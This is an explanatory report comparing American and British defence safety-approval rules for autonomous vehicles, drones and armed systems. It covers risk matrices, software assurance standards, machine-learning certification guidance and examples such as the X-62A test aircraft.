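For the same driverless vehicle, the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, asks a project to list the hazards, reduce each one, and get a sufficiently senior official to accept the remaining risk. An American laboratory would rarely have to write a single argument that the whole vehicle is safe. The project needs more approvals if soldiers join a trial, or if the machine flies or carries a weapon.

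### Severity, probability and a signature

The method comes from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* (2012), which covers equipment from design to disposal, including tests. Engineers rate each hazard by how bad the accident could be and how likely it is. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists a September 2023 revision as current.

In the 2012 text, a catastrophic accident kills someone, permanently and totally disables them, or costs at least $10 million. A critical one causes a permanent partial disability or puts at least three people in hospital. A marginal one makes somebody miss at least a day of work, and a negligible one does less harm than that. The two ratings together give the level of risk.

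| Chance of the accident | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

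The numbers are examples from an appendix. The main text defines the levels in words, such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item" for Occasional. A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that the designers have removed.

The Department's acquisition rules determine who may accept each level of risk. A programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks go to the executive who oversees a group of programmes, and High risks go to the official in charge of all buying for the Army, Navy or Air Force. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

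The Department of Defense defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. It expects engineers to reduce risks as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. British duty holders have less freedom to accept a risk, because they must reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

### One hazard, three answers

One hazard is that the camp vehicle fails to stop for a soldier on foot. The severity is catastrophic, because a 300 kg vehicle moving at 5 metres per second can kill. The invented figures used earlier were one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours and a 5% chance that somebody is in the way. If one collision in ten is fatal, the chance of a death is 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0000005 per hour. Each vehicle drives 1,000 hours a year for fifteen years.

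| Exposure | Chance of a death | Level | Risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of driving | 1 in 2 million | Improbable | Medium | Programme manager |
| One vehicle's whole life | 1 in 133 | Occasional | High | Head of buying for the service |
| Fifty vehicles' whole lives | About 1 in 3 | Frequent | High | Head of buying for the service |

The standard lets a project choose the exposure, such as an hour or the vehicle's lifetime. The same vehicle can therefore be a Medium risk that its own manager accepts or a High risk that goes to the top of the service for acceptance. A lifetime fits the wording of the levels better than an hour. A reviewer should check which exposure the engineers used before reading the result.

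The team then adds the lidar monitor. If it catches 99% of failures, the lifetime chance of a death falls to about 1 in 13,000, which is Remote, and the risk becomes Serious. Reaching Medium would take a further 75-fold reduction in that chance. Because the Remote band covers a thousandfold range, a team could make the vehicle a hundred times safer and still need the same signature. ALARP would still require the team to consider each improvement within the band.

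The Department of Defense assesses the risk of trials separately. It defines event risk as the risk from a hazard during a particular event, with a specified configuration of hardware and software. The one-week trial with soldiers in the earlier comparison had an expected 0.015 collisions, or 0.0015 deaths if one collision in ten is fatal, which makes it a High risk. An observer who prevents nine collisions in ten would reduce the risk to Serious. Because the assessment covers a specified configuration, it no longer describes the vehicle if the team changes the software during the trial.

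Test centres can have local rules about who accepts the risk from their own facilities. Under a U.S. Air Force supplement, the commander of Arnold Engineering Development Complex, which runs wind tunnels and engine test cells, can accept a High risk without consulting anyone outside the centre, but must notify two higher safety offices within five working days. The centre also labels as "Medium" what the standard calls "Serious", so a laboratory that receives a risk assessment from elsewhere needs the matrix used to produce it as well as the label.

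### How much authority does the software have?

The standard treats software separately, and rates how much it can do before anything else can intervene.

| Category | What the software does | Example on the camp vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware when nothing can step in to prevent an accident | The planner drives with no observer and no monitor |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | The planner drives and the lidar monitor can brake |
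| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Gives commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | The planner proposes a move, a soldier confirms it, and two separate checks can block it |
| 4. Influential | Gives safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | A map of busy crossings |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no part in safety | A count of deliveries |

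The category and the severity together determine how thoroughly the team must check the software. When a failure could kill, categories 1 and 2 both require the most work: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing. Category 3 does not require the code analysis. The lidar monitor therefore reduces the risk from the vehicle but not the work of checking its planner. Adelard's approach gives a team more credit for a monitor.

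Code analysis is also a poor way to check a learned detector. The code may be short and correct, but the detector's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by training, so an engineer who reads every line still won't know whether the detector finds a soldier under a camouflage net.

If the team can't complete the required checks, it must record the software's contribution to risk at the matching level, which is High for the most critical software. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of a High risk. A senior official therefore sees the gap, but can still let the programme field software that nobody knows how to verify.

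JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) is the services' joint guide to the standard's software tasks. The standard is under review, and a technical group had identified 62 gaps in it by 2024, according to slides from NDIA, an association of defence companies. If the reviewers recommended a new edition, 882F, the Air Force would prepare it in stages.

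### The approvals in order

Accepting the risks is only part of the process. The driverless vehicle, or a drone with the same planner, could need these approvals on its way to service.

| Approval | When a project needs it | Does it apply to research? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of event risk | Before a test exposes people to a known hazard | Yes |
| Safety release | Before soldiers use or maintain a prototype in an Army test | Yes, if soldiers take part |
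| Flight clearance | Before an aircraft flies | Yes, with tighter limits for prototypes |
| First senior review | Before formal development of certain autonomous weapons | No, but it ends the research phase |
| Operational testing | Before full production or fielding | Rarely |
| Second senior review | Before fielding those weapons | No |

A safety release covers a particular event at a stated time and place, under stated conditions. It lists the remaining hazards and the limits and precautions the test unit is to observe. The British case for a trial is similar, and neither permits daily use in a camp.

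Each service has its own engineering authority for aircraft. The Navy issues an interim flight clearance, the Army an airworthiness release and the Air Force a military flight release. All three draw on the same handbook of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516. A prototype that does not meet every criterion can often still fly at lower speeds, over an empty range or with a chase aircraft.

Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use the system in realistic conditions. By law, a major programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until the Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has reported on those tests. In May 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the Director's office to 46 government staff, about half its previous size.

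The Department of Defense published a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems (DoDM 5000.101) in December 2024 and a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems in February 2025. Developmental testing checks whether a design works and meets its requirements. The Department's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* announced a further guide, which gives programme managers safety principles for running programmes and for designing and operating uncrewed systems.

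### Who reviews autonomous weapons?

The most demanding approval applies only to weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, however independently they drive.

If a team mounts a gun on a driverless vehicle, whether the system needs a senior review depends on who chooses the targets and what the targets are.

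| What the armed vehicle does | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Fires only at targets that a soldier has selected | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Shoots down drones attacking a staffed base, while an operator supervises | No, because the directive exempts this kind of defence against equipment |
| Selects and shoots at people without further input | Yes |

Three of the Department's most senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development. Two of the same officials and one new one must approve it again before fielding. At the first review, the officials verify that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, that it limits where and for how long the weapon can engage targets, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second, they look for test results, trained operators, a way to monitor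 changes once the weapon is in use, and a demonstration that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

For a major programme, formal development begins at a decision called Milestone B. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the risk-reduction phase. A laboratory can therefore build and test an armed prototype before any senior review, although the directive's rules on design, safety and testing already apply. The directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, but a prototype that a unit takes on operations counts as fielded, whatever the project calls it.

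A weapon also needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive does not specify how large a change that is, so a team that retrains its targeting software every fortnight would have to make this judgement repeatedly. The Department of Defense also requires suitable tests of any change made after initial operational testing, to ensure that critical safety features still work.

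The effect of the senior review is hard to judge. In 2023 Breaking Defense reported a Pentagon statement suggesting that no system had yet needed one. Either no programme met the criteria, or any that did had received the waiver that the deputy secretary of defence can grant for urgent military need. DefenseScoop (2026) found that the Department had still said little about how it had applied the directive.

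The directive is due to change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 that it be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The memorandum aims to speed up adoption, but it also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and sets a 120-day deadline for standard test methods. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth what would limit the danger if the revision shortened testing. After the 90-day deadline had passed, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the Department's policy.

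### Orders to buy and test faster

The rules for small drones have changed faster than the directive. In July 2025, a month after an executive order on drones, Hegseth withdrew earlier restrictions and let colonels and Navy captains buy and test small drones. He also had the Department account for drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. Britain's June 2026 change has a similar weight limit and also moved decisions about drones closer to the units that fly them.

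The stockpile had reached about 500,000 drones by November 2026, according to the Pentagon's technology chief in Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*. In a fleet that large, even an "improbable" accident can happen regularly. If each drone flew only ten hours a year and there was one death per 2 million flight hours, the fleet would kill two or three people a year.

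A 2026 memo on weapons that shoot down drones goes further and tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk, according to a government release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials must reuse relevant test data and earlier approvals, and can grant interim approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. An official who refuses a request must document the reasons. If an official takes no action for 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

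Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo on 10 November. Under the memo's sensible rule on weapons safety, the services will not repeat a review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves time only if somebody has recorded the configuration precisely. A busy reviewer could mistake an unchanged launcher with a new detector for the same system.

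The organisations that test uncrewed systems are changing too. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to plan an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should start work by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that, in the meantime, one office handles development and developmental testing of uncrewed systems, and a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. Putting testers and operators together should help faults get fixed sooner after they are found. But people under orders to deploy a system quickly may find it harder to report that it isn't ready.

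### The X-62A

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies in California, is the best-known American example of an aircraft flown by a learned controller that no one had yet certified. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme went from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft in less than three years, according to the agency's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In early December 2022, the programme's developers loaded their software onto the X-62A and flew it several times over a few days.

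DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software by September 2023. The Air Force Research Laboratory was testing its own software on the same aircraft, and engineers could switch between the two sets of algorithms in minutes. Several times, pilots tested both within hours of each other.

The team could work this quickly because the learned software did not have to be trustworthy by itself. Safety pilots aboard the aircraft could switch the software off, although DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. The X-62A had also spent decades imitating other aircraft for test pilots. A separate run-time monitor disconnects the experimental controls when the aircraft reaches a set limit and hands the aircraft back to the pilot.

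The tests also became harder in steps. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks between the X-62A and a crewed F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, equal to 1,760 feet per second, they were about 1.1 seconds apart. A safety pilot who needs two seconds to react would have to take over when the aircraft were more than 3,500 feet apart, before knowing whether the software was about to turn away. At such speeds, safety depends heavily on limits and separation rules that the team sets before take-off.

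The flights showed that a team can safely test a changing machine-learned controller inside these protections. They are much weaker evidence of how safe the controller would be without the protections. Even if all 21 flights had tested identical software, the absence of dangerous failures would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 13% per flight. Because the software changed so many times between flights, the record supports an even weaker claim about the final version.

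The X-62A has since moved on to other tasks. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, flew in its front seat, according to Hatch and Kozaitis in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. In a later campaign the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, using target information from an infrared sensor, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. In recent tests, engineers added outside software, safety constraints and new hardware within three months. The aircraft has also flown missile-evasion tests, for which student test pilots helped define the threats and evaluate the software's decisions, according to Bolt Flight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*.

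The next step was to fly uncrewed combat aircraft, which the Air Force wants to operate alongside its fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. By February 2026 the Air Force was adding mission software from other companies to both. Neither aircraft has a cockpit, so the last safeguard has to be an automatic limit, a remote operator with a working radio link or an empty piece of airspace. A team that moves software from the X-62A to one of these aircraft therefore has to replace the safety pilot with another safeguard and revise its safety argument to match.

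### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA had already funded research on how to build such an argument through its Assured Autonomy programme, launched in 2017 to find ways of assuring systems that contain learned components. Engineers were to give provisional assurance during design, then keep checking and updating it as the system and its surroundings changed. A conventional approval assumes that the design has settled, so it is poorly suited to a system that keeps learning.

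The programme mainly produced tools. Some can prove limits on what a neural network will output for a given range of inputs, and others monitor a network while it runs. In one test problem from Boeing, a network used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline, and the researchers added monitors that could slow or stop the aircraft when the network became unreliable.

Vanderbilt University contributed software that lets engineers attach design models, test results and proofs to individual claims in a safety argument. Ramakrishna and colleagues planned to add their tool for drafting assurance cases to this software. In their work on a model car, the camera worked best in even light of 800 to 1,000 lumens and the lidar reached 12 metres. The researchers stored these conditions with the evidence for each part, so someone who wants to drive the car outdoors can see which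 claims no longer have support.

These tools are for writing what the British would call a safety case, and American programme managers are free to use them. But the programme did not create a new route to approval, and MIL-STD-882E still does not require a single, overall safety argument.

### What each country's system makes easy to miss

Combinations of hazards are the easiest thing to miss in the American system. For the 100 kg drone, engine failure and loss of the radio link would be listed and signed for separately, even though an engine failure also cut the radio link. The matrix also has no step for adding up forty Medium risks, each of which the programme manager could accept separately.

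MIL-STD-882E includes optional tasks that address part of this problem. One is an analysis of systems that operate together, which would suit a swarm. Another is a safety assessment report, which evaluates all the hazards and their risks before testing or operation and is the nearest equivalent to a British safety case report. The Department of Defense requires neither. If a contract invokes the standard without naming any tasks, only its definitions and general requirements apply. A laboratory that may later sell to both the United States and Britain should ask for its contract to include the report.

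The British system makes it easier to overlook one serious hazard in a long, reassuring argument, as happened with Nimrod. Under the American rules, a named official should sign to accept each serious hazard, so an auditor can check for missing signatures without first following the whole argument. But a signature shows only that the official accepted the risk as described. The official may have seen the hourly figure when the lifetime figure was 15,000 times higher.

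The two countries also differ in who accepts the risk. A British duty holder is accountable for the activity itself and can refuse to carry it out. In an American programme, the people who accept risks are mostly responsible for buying the system, so they also worry about its cost and schedule. To balance this, users must formally agree before High and Serious risks are accepted. The programme manager can accept a Medium risk, which can include a very small chance of death, without the users' agreement.

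For research on unarmed systems, Britain's JSP 936 sets clearer duties than US policy does. The Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI come from a 2021 memo, which is not a department instruction, according to the official who directed a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the watchdog of the US Congress. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps with training had filled only three of ten posts.

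The audit covered ten projects, too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. However, it was carried out by an outside auditor, whereas the 2025 British review of JSP 936 relied on self-reporting by organisations. Both reviews found a shortage of qualified people, but neither measured whether the rules had prevented an accident.

There is no good evidence that either country's system is faster. The X-62A team took less than a year to go from installing AI software to flying against a crewed fighter. BAE Systems took about eleven months to get Herne to its first dive, very probably using a structured assurance case. Both teams started with a proven vehicle and worked in controlled areas, which probably mattered more than the form of their safety paperwork. A fair comparison would follow similar prototypes in both countries from first trial to service, and count accidents,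 delays and projects that failed to get approval. Neither government publishes those figures for autonomous systems.

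## Which standards apply to software and machine-learned components?

A British duty holder and an American programme manager both depend on engineers having checked a machine's software properly. For decades, civil standards have defined a proper check for conventional code, but the nearest equivalent for machine-learned components in aircraft was still a draft in late 2026. A research team therefore has to combine mature rules for its conventional code with newer guidance for its machine-learned components.

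### Following one requirement down to the code

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 109 Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026) explains that a coding error causes the same failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. DCOP 109 covers munitions and explosives, but this reasoning applies to any software. Errors tend to enter early, when engineers misunderstand what the software must do or make mistakes turning the design into code. Tests can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain, because most programs have too many combinations of inputs to try. Software standards therefore control how developers write a program, and require more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

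The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which dates from December 2011 and has a European equivalent, ED-12C. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), accepts DO-178C as one way to satisfy the agency's rules, but an applicant can propose another that is equally safe. The standard calls for five plans, each 40 to 50 pages long according to the *DO-178C Introduction White Paper* from AFuzion, a company that sells training in the standard.

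DO-178C relies on traceability. Engineers divide each system requirement into high-level requirements for the software, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from. They record which requirement each piece of code implements. On the camp vehicle, this works for the lidar monitor but does not work for the learned detector.

| Level | Lidar monitor | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
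| System requirement | Stop at least 2 metres short of any person in the path | Stop at least 2 metres short of any person in the path |
| High-level requirement | Brake while the vehicle can still stop in the space ahead | Report at least 99 in 100 people within 15 metres, whatever their posture |
| Low-level requirement | Brake if the gap is less than 2 + 0.2v + v²/3 metres | None that an engineer can write |
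| Implementation | A few lines of code | Perhaps 20 million numbers set by training |

An engineer can read the monitor's code and see that it matches the formula. Engineers also trace the code back to the requirements, because code that serves no requirement should not be there. At full speed the monitor should brake at about 11.3 metres, so tests with gaps of 12 and 11 metres try both outcomes of the rule. If a programmer has left in a maintenance mode that disables the brakes, those two tests will never run it, and a tool that records which lines have run will show the engineers the unexplained code.

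Engineers learn nothing about the detector from the same technique. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a neural network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. A detector trained without pictures of people lying down performs the same kind of arithmetic as one trained on thousands of them. Engineers cannot identify which of the detector's 20 million numbers implement "lying down", and retraining may change all of them at once.

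The team can still test the high-level requirement and set matching requirements for the training images, but it can no longer do the line-by-line check that can catch behaviour nobody thought to test. DO-178C still suits the program that loads the images and passes on the detector's outputs, because that program is ordinary code.

### Defence Standard 00-055

For British defence systems, Defence Standard 00-055 sets safety objectives for software, and the supplier proposes a civil standard for meeting them. British defence has no military standard for how to develop software. Defence Standard 00-055 supports Defence Standard 00-056, which covers the safety of the whole system. The current issue of 00-055, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), applies to software and programmable chips.

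*Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) recounts that the Ministry of Defence declared Def Stan 00-55 obsolete in April 2005 and expected 00-056 to guide software suppliers instead. Several attempts to write that guidance failed, and suppliers kept downloading the obsolete document, so the Ministry reissued it.

A supplier must meet six objectives:

1. Define safety requirements for the software's part in each hazard.
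2. Preserve the intent of those requirements when dividing them into smaller ones.
3. Demonstrate that the software satisfies them.
4. Find and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including any that comes from data.
5. Provide confidence in proportion to the software's contribution to risk.
6. Address the safety consequences of software that adapts.

None of these objectives refers to lines of code, so a learned detector could in principle meet all six. The second is the hardest to meet, because training produces the detector's detailed design and nobody can read that design to check whether it preserves the intent.

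The standard includes instructions for adopting three civil standards, in order of preference: IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general, DO-178 for aircraft software, and DO-254 for aircraft electronics. A supplier that wants to use something else, such as York's AMLAS method for its detector, must show how the method meets the objectives, and an independent evaluator should assess the proposal.

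IEC 61508, the Ministry's first choice, fits machine learning badly. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 and has tables of measures for developers to apply at each level. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, considered adding tables for machine learning. They saw no good way to make the new measures as effective as the old ones, because the standard does not state how effective its software measures are. Its numerical targets cover only random hardware faults. At SIL 4, a function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, whereas Adler and Klaes put typical errors in learned classifiers at between one in 10 and one in 1,000. Classifiers have improved since 2022, but choosing measures from a table is unlikely to close a gap that was at least tenfold.

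Adler and Klaes therefore recommend an assurance case, in which the team argues that its chosen measures are sufficient for its particular machine. They were writing about European machinery rules, which did not provide for assurance cases. British defence already requires safety cases, so a team can include this argument in its safety case even when the tables do not help.

The Ministry of Defence also reports that projects should agree before signing a contract which civil standard the supplier will follow and how much evidence it will deliver, but often overlook both. Without agreement on the evidence, the customer is likely to find it poor or missing. The contract should describe each document, because companies and countries use different titles for the same thing. A laboratory buying a trained detector could at least ask for a functional hazard analysis, which works out what happens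 when each function fails, and for the right to inspect any test report the supplier cites.

### Guidance written for machine learning

Several organisations have tried to fill the gap left by conventional standards. By late 2026 they had reached different stages.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Critical Systems Club objectives | Published, voluntary | AI and machine learning in any sector |
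| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance | Mainly supervised learning, with a person using or overseeing the system |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Proposed in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems with little or no human intervention |
| EASA detailed specifications (NPA 2025-07) | Proposed in November 2025 | Trustworthiness rules to support the EU's AI Act |
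| SAE and EUROCAE standard (ARP6983 / ED-324) | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Fixed models from supervised learning, up to level C |

The guide from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British network of safety engineers, is probably the easiest of these for a laboratory to use. According to the club's *Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group*, the guide has 45 objectives in three frameworks, each with an explanation and examples of how to meet it. It is meant to support a safety case and does not prescribe a development process, so a team can start using it halfway through a project. But it relies on the team's judgement, and a team new to safety work may not know when it has done enough.

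EASA's concept paper is much more detailed, and its Issue 2 is 283 pages long. Its central idea is learning assurance, which is planned work to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well on data it has not seen. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA turns this into a W by adding a second V for preparing data, training the model and verifying it.

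One objective requires a measurable limit on how much worse the model could perform outside its tests. Suppose the camp vehicle's detector misses 10 people in 1,000 independent test encounters. The measured miss rate is 1%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 1.7%. A team whose detector must find at least 99 in 100 people has therefore not yet shown that it meets the requirement. The 1.7% limit holds only if the test encounters are representative of those in the camp where the vehicle will drive.

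Another objective covers moving a model from the training computer to the machine. Engineers often round the model's numbers so that it runs faster on a small processor. The rounded model might find 97 people in 100 where the original found 99. EASA wants developers to document such changes and show that they have not made the model worse.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only offline supervised learning, and no learned components at levels A or B. The required rigour is not automatically reduced when the learned part is a small piece of a larger system. When it opened the consultation on the proposed Issue 3, EASA (2026) announced that this issue extends to systems whose user may not be present during the operation. EASA (2026) still called Issue 3 "proposed" in a September conference paper, so a contract written in late 2026 should cite Issue 2.

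### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce the machine-learning guidance that DO-178C lacks. It first published a comparison of existing standards with machine learning, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The first ballot on the new standard closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft. The target was then June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives the end of December 2026, with supporting information and worked examples to follow in mid-2027.

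The draft treats each learned model and the data processing it needs as one unit. Engineers verify the unit against its own requirements, then use the existing standards to implement it in ordinary software and hardware. The first issue will cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only at level C or below. It will exclude reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method by which many experimental flight controllers learn.

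According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a more basic objection, which is that the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to measure properties of the model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data covers the permitted conditions.

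A team with poor records could still measure an old model's error and sensitivity, but would struggle to meet the draft's process requirements or the FAA's data requirements.

The FAA has also shown that a regulator can agree on a method before a standard exists. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, wanted to use a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose this function because a wrong recommendation would do little harm, which put the function at level D. The company described the network, its operational design domain, the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved a way of showing compliance for that use. A learned planner that steers a drone would be a much harder case, but its developers could prepare descriptions of the same four things.

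### What the Military Aviation Authority wants

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) is a notice about AI that can influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It took effect on 10 October, but it is guidance and creates no new regulation. The Authority treats AI like any other way of building a system, so developers must assure the resulting system to the level that its risk requires.

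The Authority accepts that this is harder with AI, mainly because of low-level requirements and how to verify them. It says it cannot yet prescribe a solution that is independent of the surrounding system's design. The resulting risks may be difficult to quantify, and the safety case should include the uncertainty in any risk figure.

For early applications, the Authority recommends well-understood training methods, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets. Developers should then freeze the model and use it within a defined operational design domain. They should also design the aircraft to depend less on the AI, for example by adding safety monitors built with traditional techniques.

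For the 100 kg drone, this would mean freezing the learned planner before the formal trials and adding a run-time monitor for height and distance from the range boundary. The team would still have to assure the planner.

### What does "at least equivalent" mean?

When AI replaces a person or older software that already has a performance target, the Military Aviation Authority wants developers to ask whether that target is still acceptable. If it is, they may be able to argue that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent". "Globally" suggests an overall comparison, but the Authority's notice does not explain how to make one.

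Suppose software takes over from remote pilots the job of spotting other aircraft. These figures are invented.

| | Pilots spot | Software spots |
|---|---|---|
| In daylight | 95% | 99% |
| At dusk | 90% | 80% |
| Overall, with 10% of encounters at dusk | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| Overall, with 60% of encounters at dusk | 92% | 87.6% |

The software is better overall for a unit that flies mostly by day and worse for one that flies mostly at dusk. Even the daytime unit would miss twice as many aircraft at dusk as before. Anyone claiming equivalence therefore needs to state the mix of conditions, and the duty holder should see the result for each condition as well as the average. The Authority's requirement to define targets for the operating context supports this.

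An old target might also no longer be good enough, because pilots' mistakes vary but drones running the same model all make the same ones. If fifty such drones fly together, an unusual sunset could make them all miss the same aircraft.

### Systems that keep learning in use

The Authority is most wary of adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour during use in response to feedback. It expects them to bring "significant certification challenges" if they perform safety-related functions. On an uncrewed aircraft, adaptation would probably leave an assurance deficit, a gap between the confidence the risk requires and the confidence the evidence provides. The team might have to compensate with manual overrides, kill switches, an independent safety net or limits on where the aircraft flies.

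For example, if ten drones adjust their planners to the wind on every flight, after a month there will be ten different planners, none of which is the one the team tested. A laboratory can get much of the same benefit by collecting the flight data, retraining one planner on the ground, testing it and installing it on all ten. The camp vehicle's fortnightly retraining works this way. Its detector stays fixed between retrainings, although each new version needs fresh evidence.

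Neither the Authority nor Defence Standard 00-055 bans adaptation. A laboratory can still study it inside a closed net or over an empty range, where safety does not depend on what the software learns.

### Early contact, and what to do when no standard fits

For a certified aircraft, the applicant should raise a Military Certification Review Item, a formal way to get the Military Aviation Authority's agreement on how to assure the AI. Air traffic equipment has a similar procedure. For other uncrewed aircraft, the Authority recommends an early discussion. It lists EASA's guidance, AMLAS, the Safety-Critical Systems Club objectives and the unfinished SAE and EUROCAE standard as sources that may help, though none is automatically sufficient.

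If a team cannot comply because no suitable standard exists or the AI is too unpredictable, the notice still requires the Air System Safety Case to show how the aircraft meets the fundamental principles behind the regulations. Evidence should come from trials, tests and analysis, and operators must keep monitoring the system for counter-evidence once it is in use. The team should also acknowledge that the AI may behave anomalously, and mitigate the effects.

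Extra testing cannot fill the whole gap, because the Authority regards testing in every foreseeable condition as infeasible and no substitute for proper development assurance. Developers must therefore provide that assurance for a learned component even though the aviation standard for it is unfinished. The practical answer is to agree on a method such as AMLAS with the Authority and to have the conventional monitor support as much of the safety claim as possible. If no simple monitor can do that, the team may have to keep a person in control or leave the function out.

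### Borrowed standards and an enemy who cheats

Defence borrows most of its software standards from industry. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), by the European Defence Agency's TAID Working Group, lists 56 standards, including IEC 61508, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and a railway signalling standard. Half of them were drafts, proposals or otherwise unpublished in May 2025, so a team had far fewer than 56 to comply with.

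For a ground vehicle, the car industry's standards are more relevant than aviation's. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken camera. Its companion, ISO/PAS 21448, covers equipment that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as a working camera and detector that miss a soldier under a camouflage net. Adler and Klaes note that ISO/PAS 21448 was written for driver assistance and that higher levels of automation might need additional measures.

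UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, goes further in covering driverless vehicles. It was first published in April 2020 and requires a safety case for the whole product, which makes it a natural reference for British defence. The SAE and EUROCAE committee drew on it, but the European Defence Agency group did not list it.

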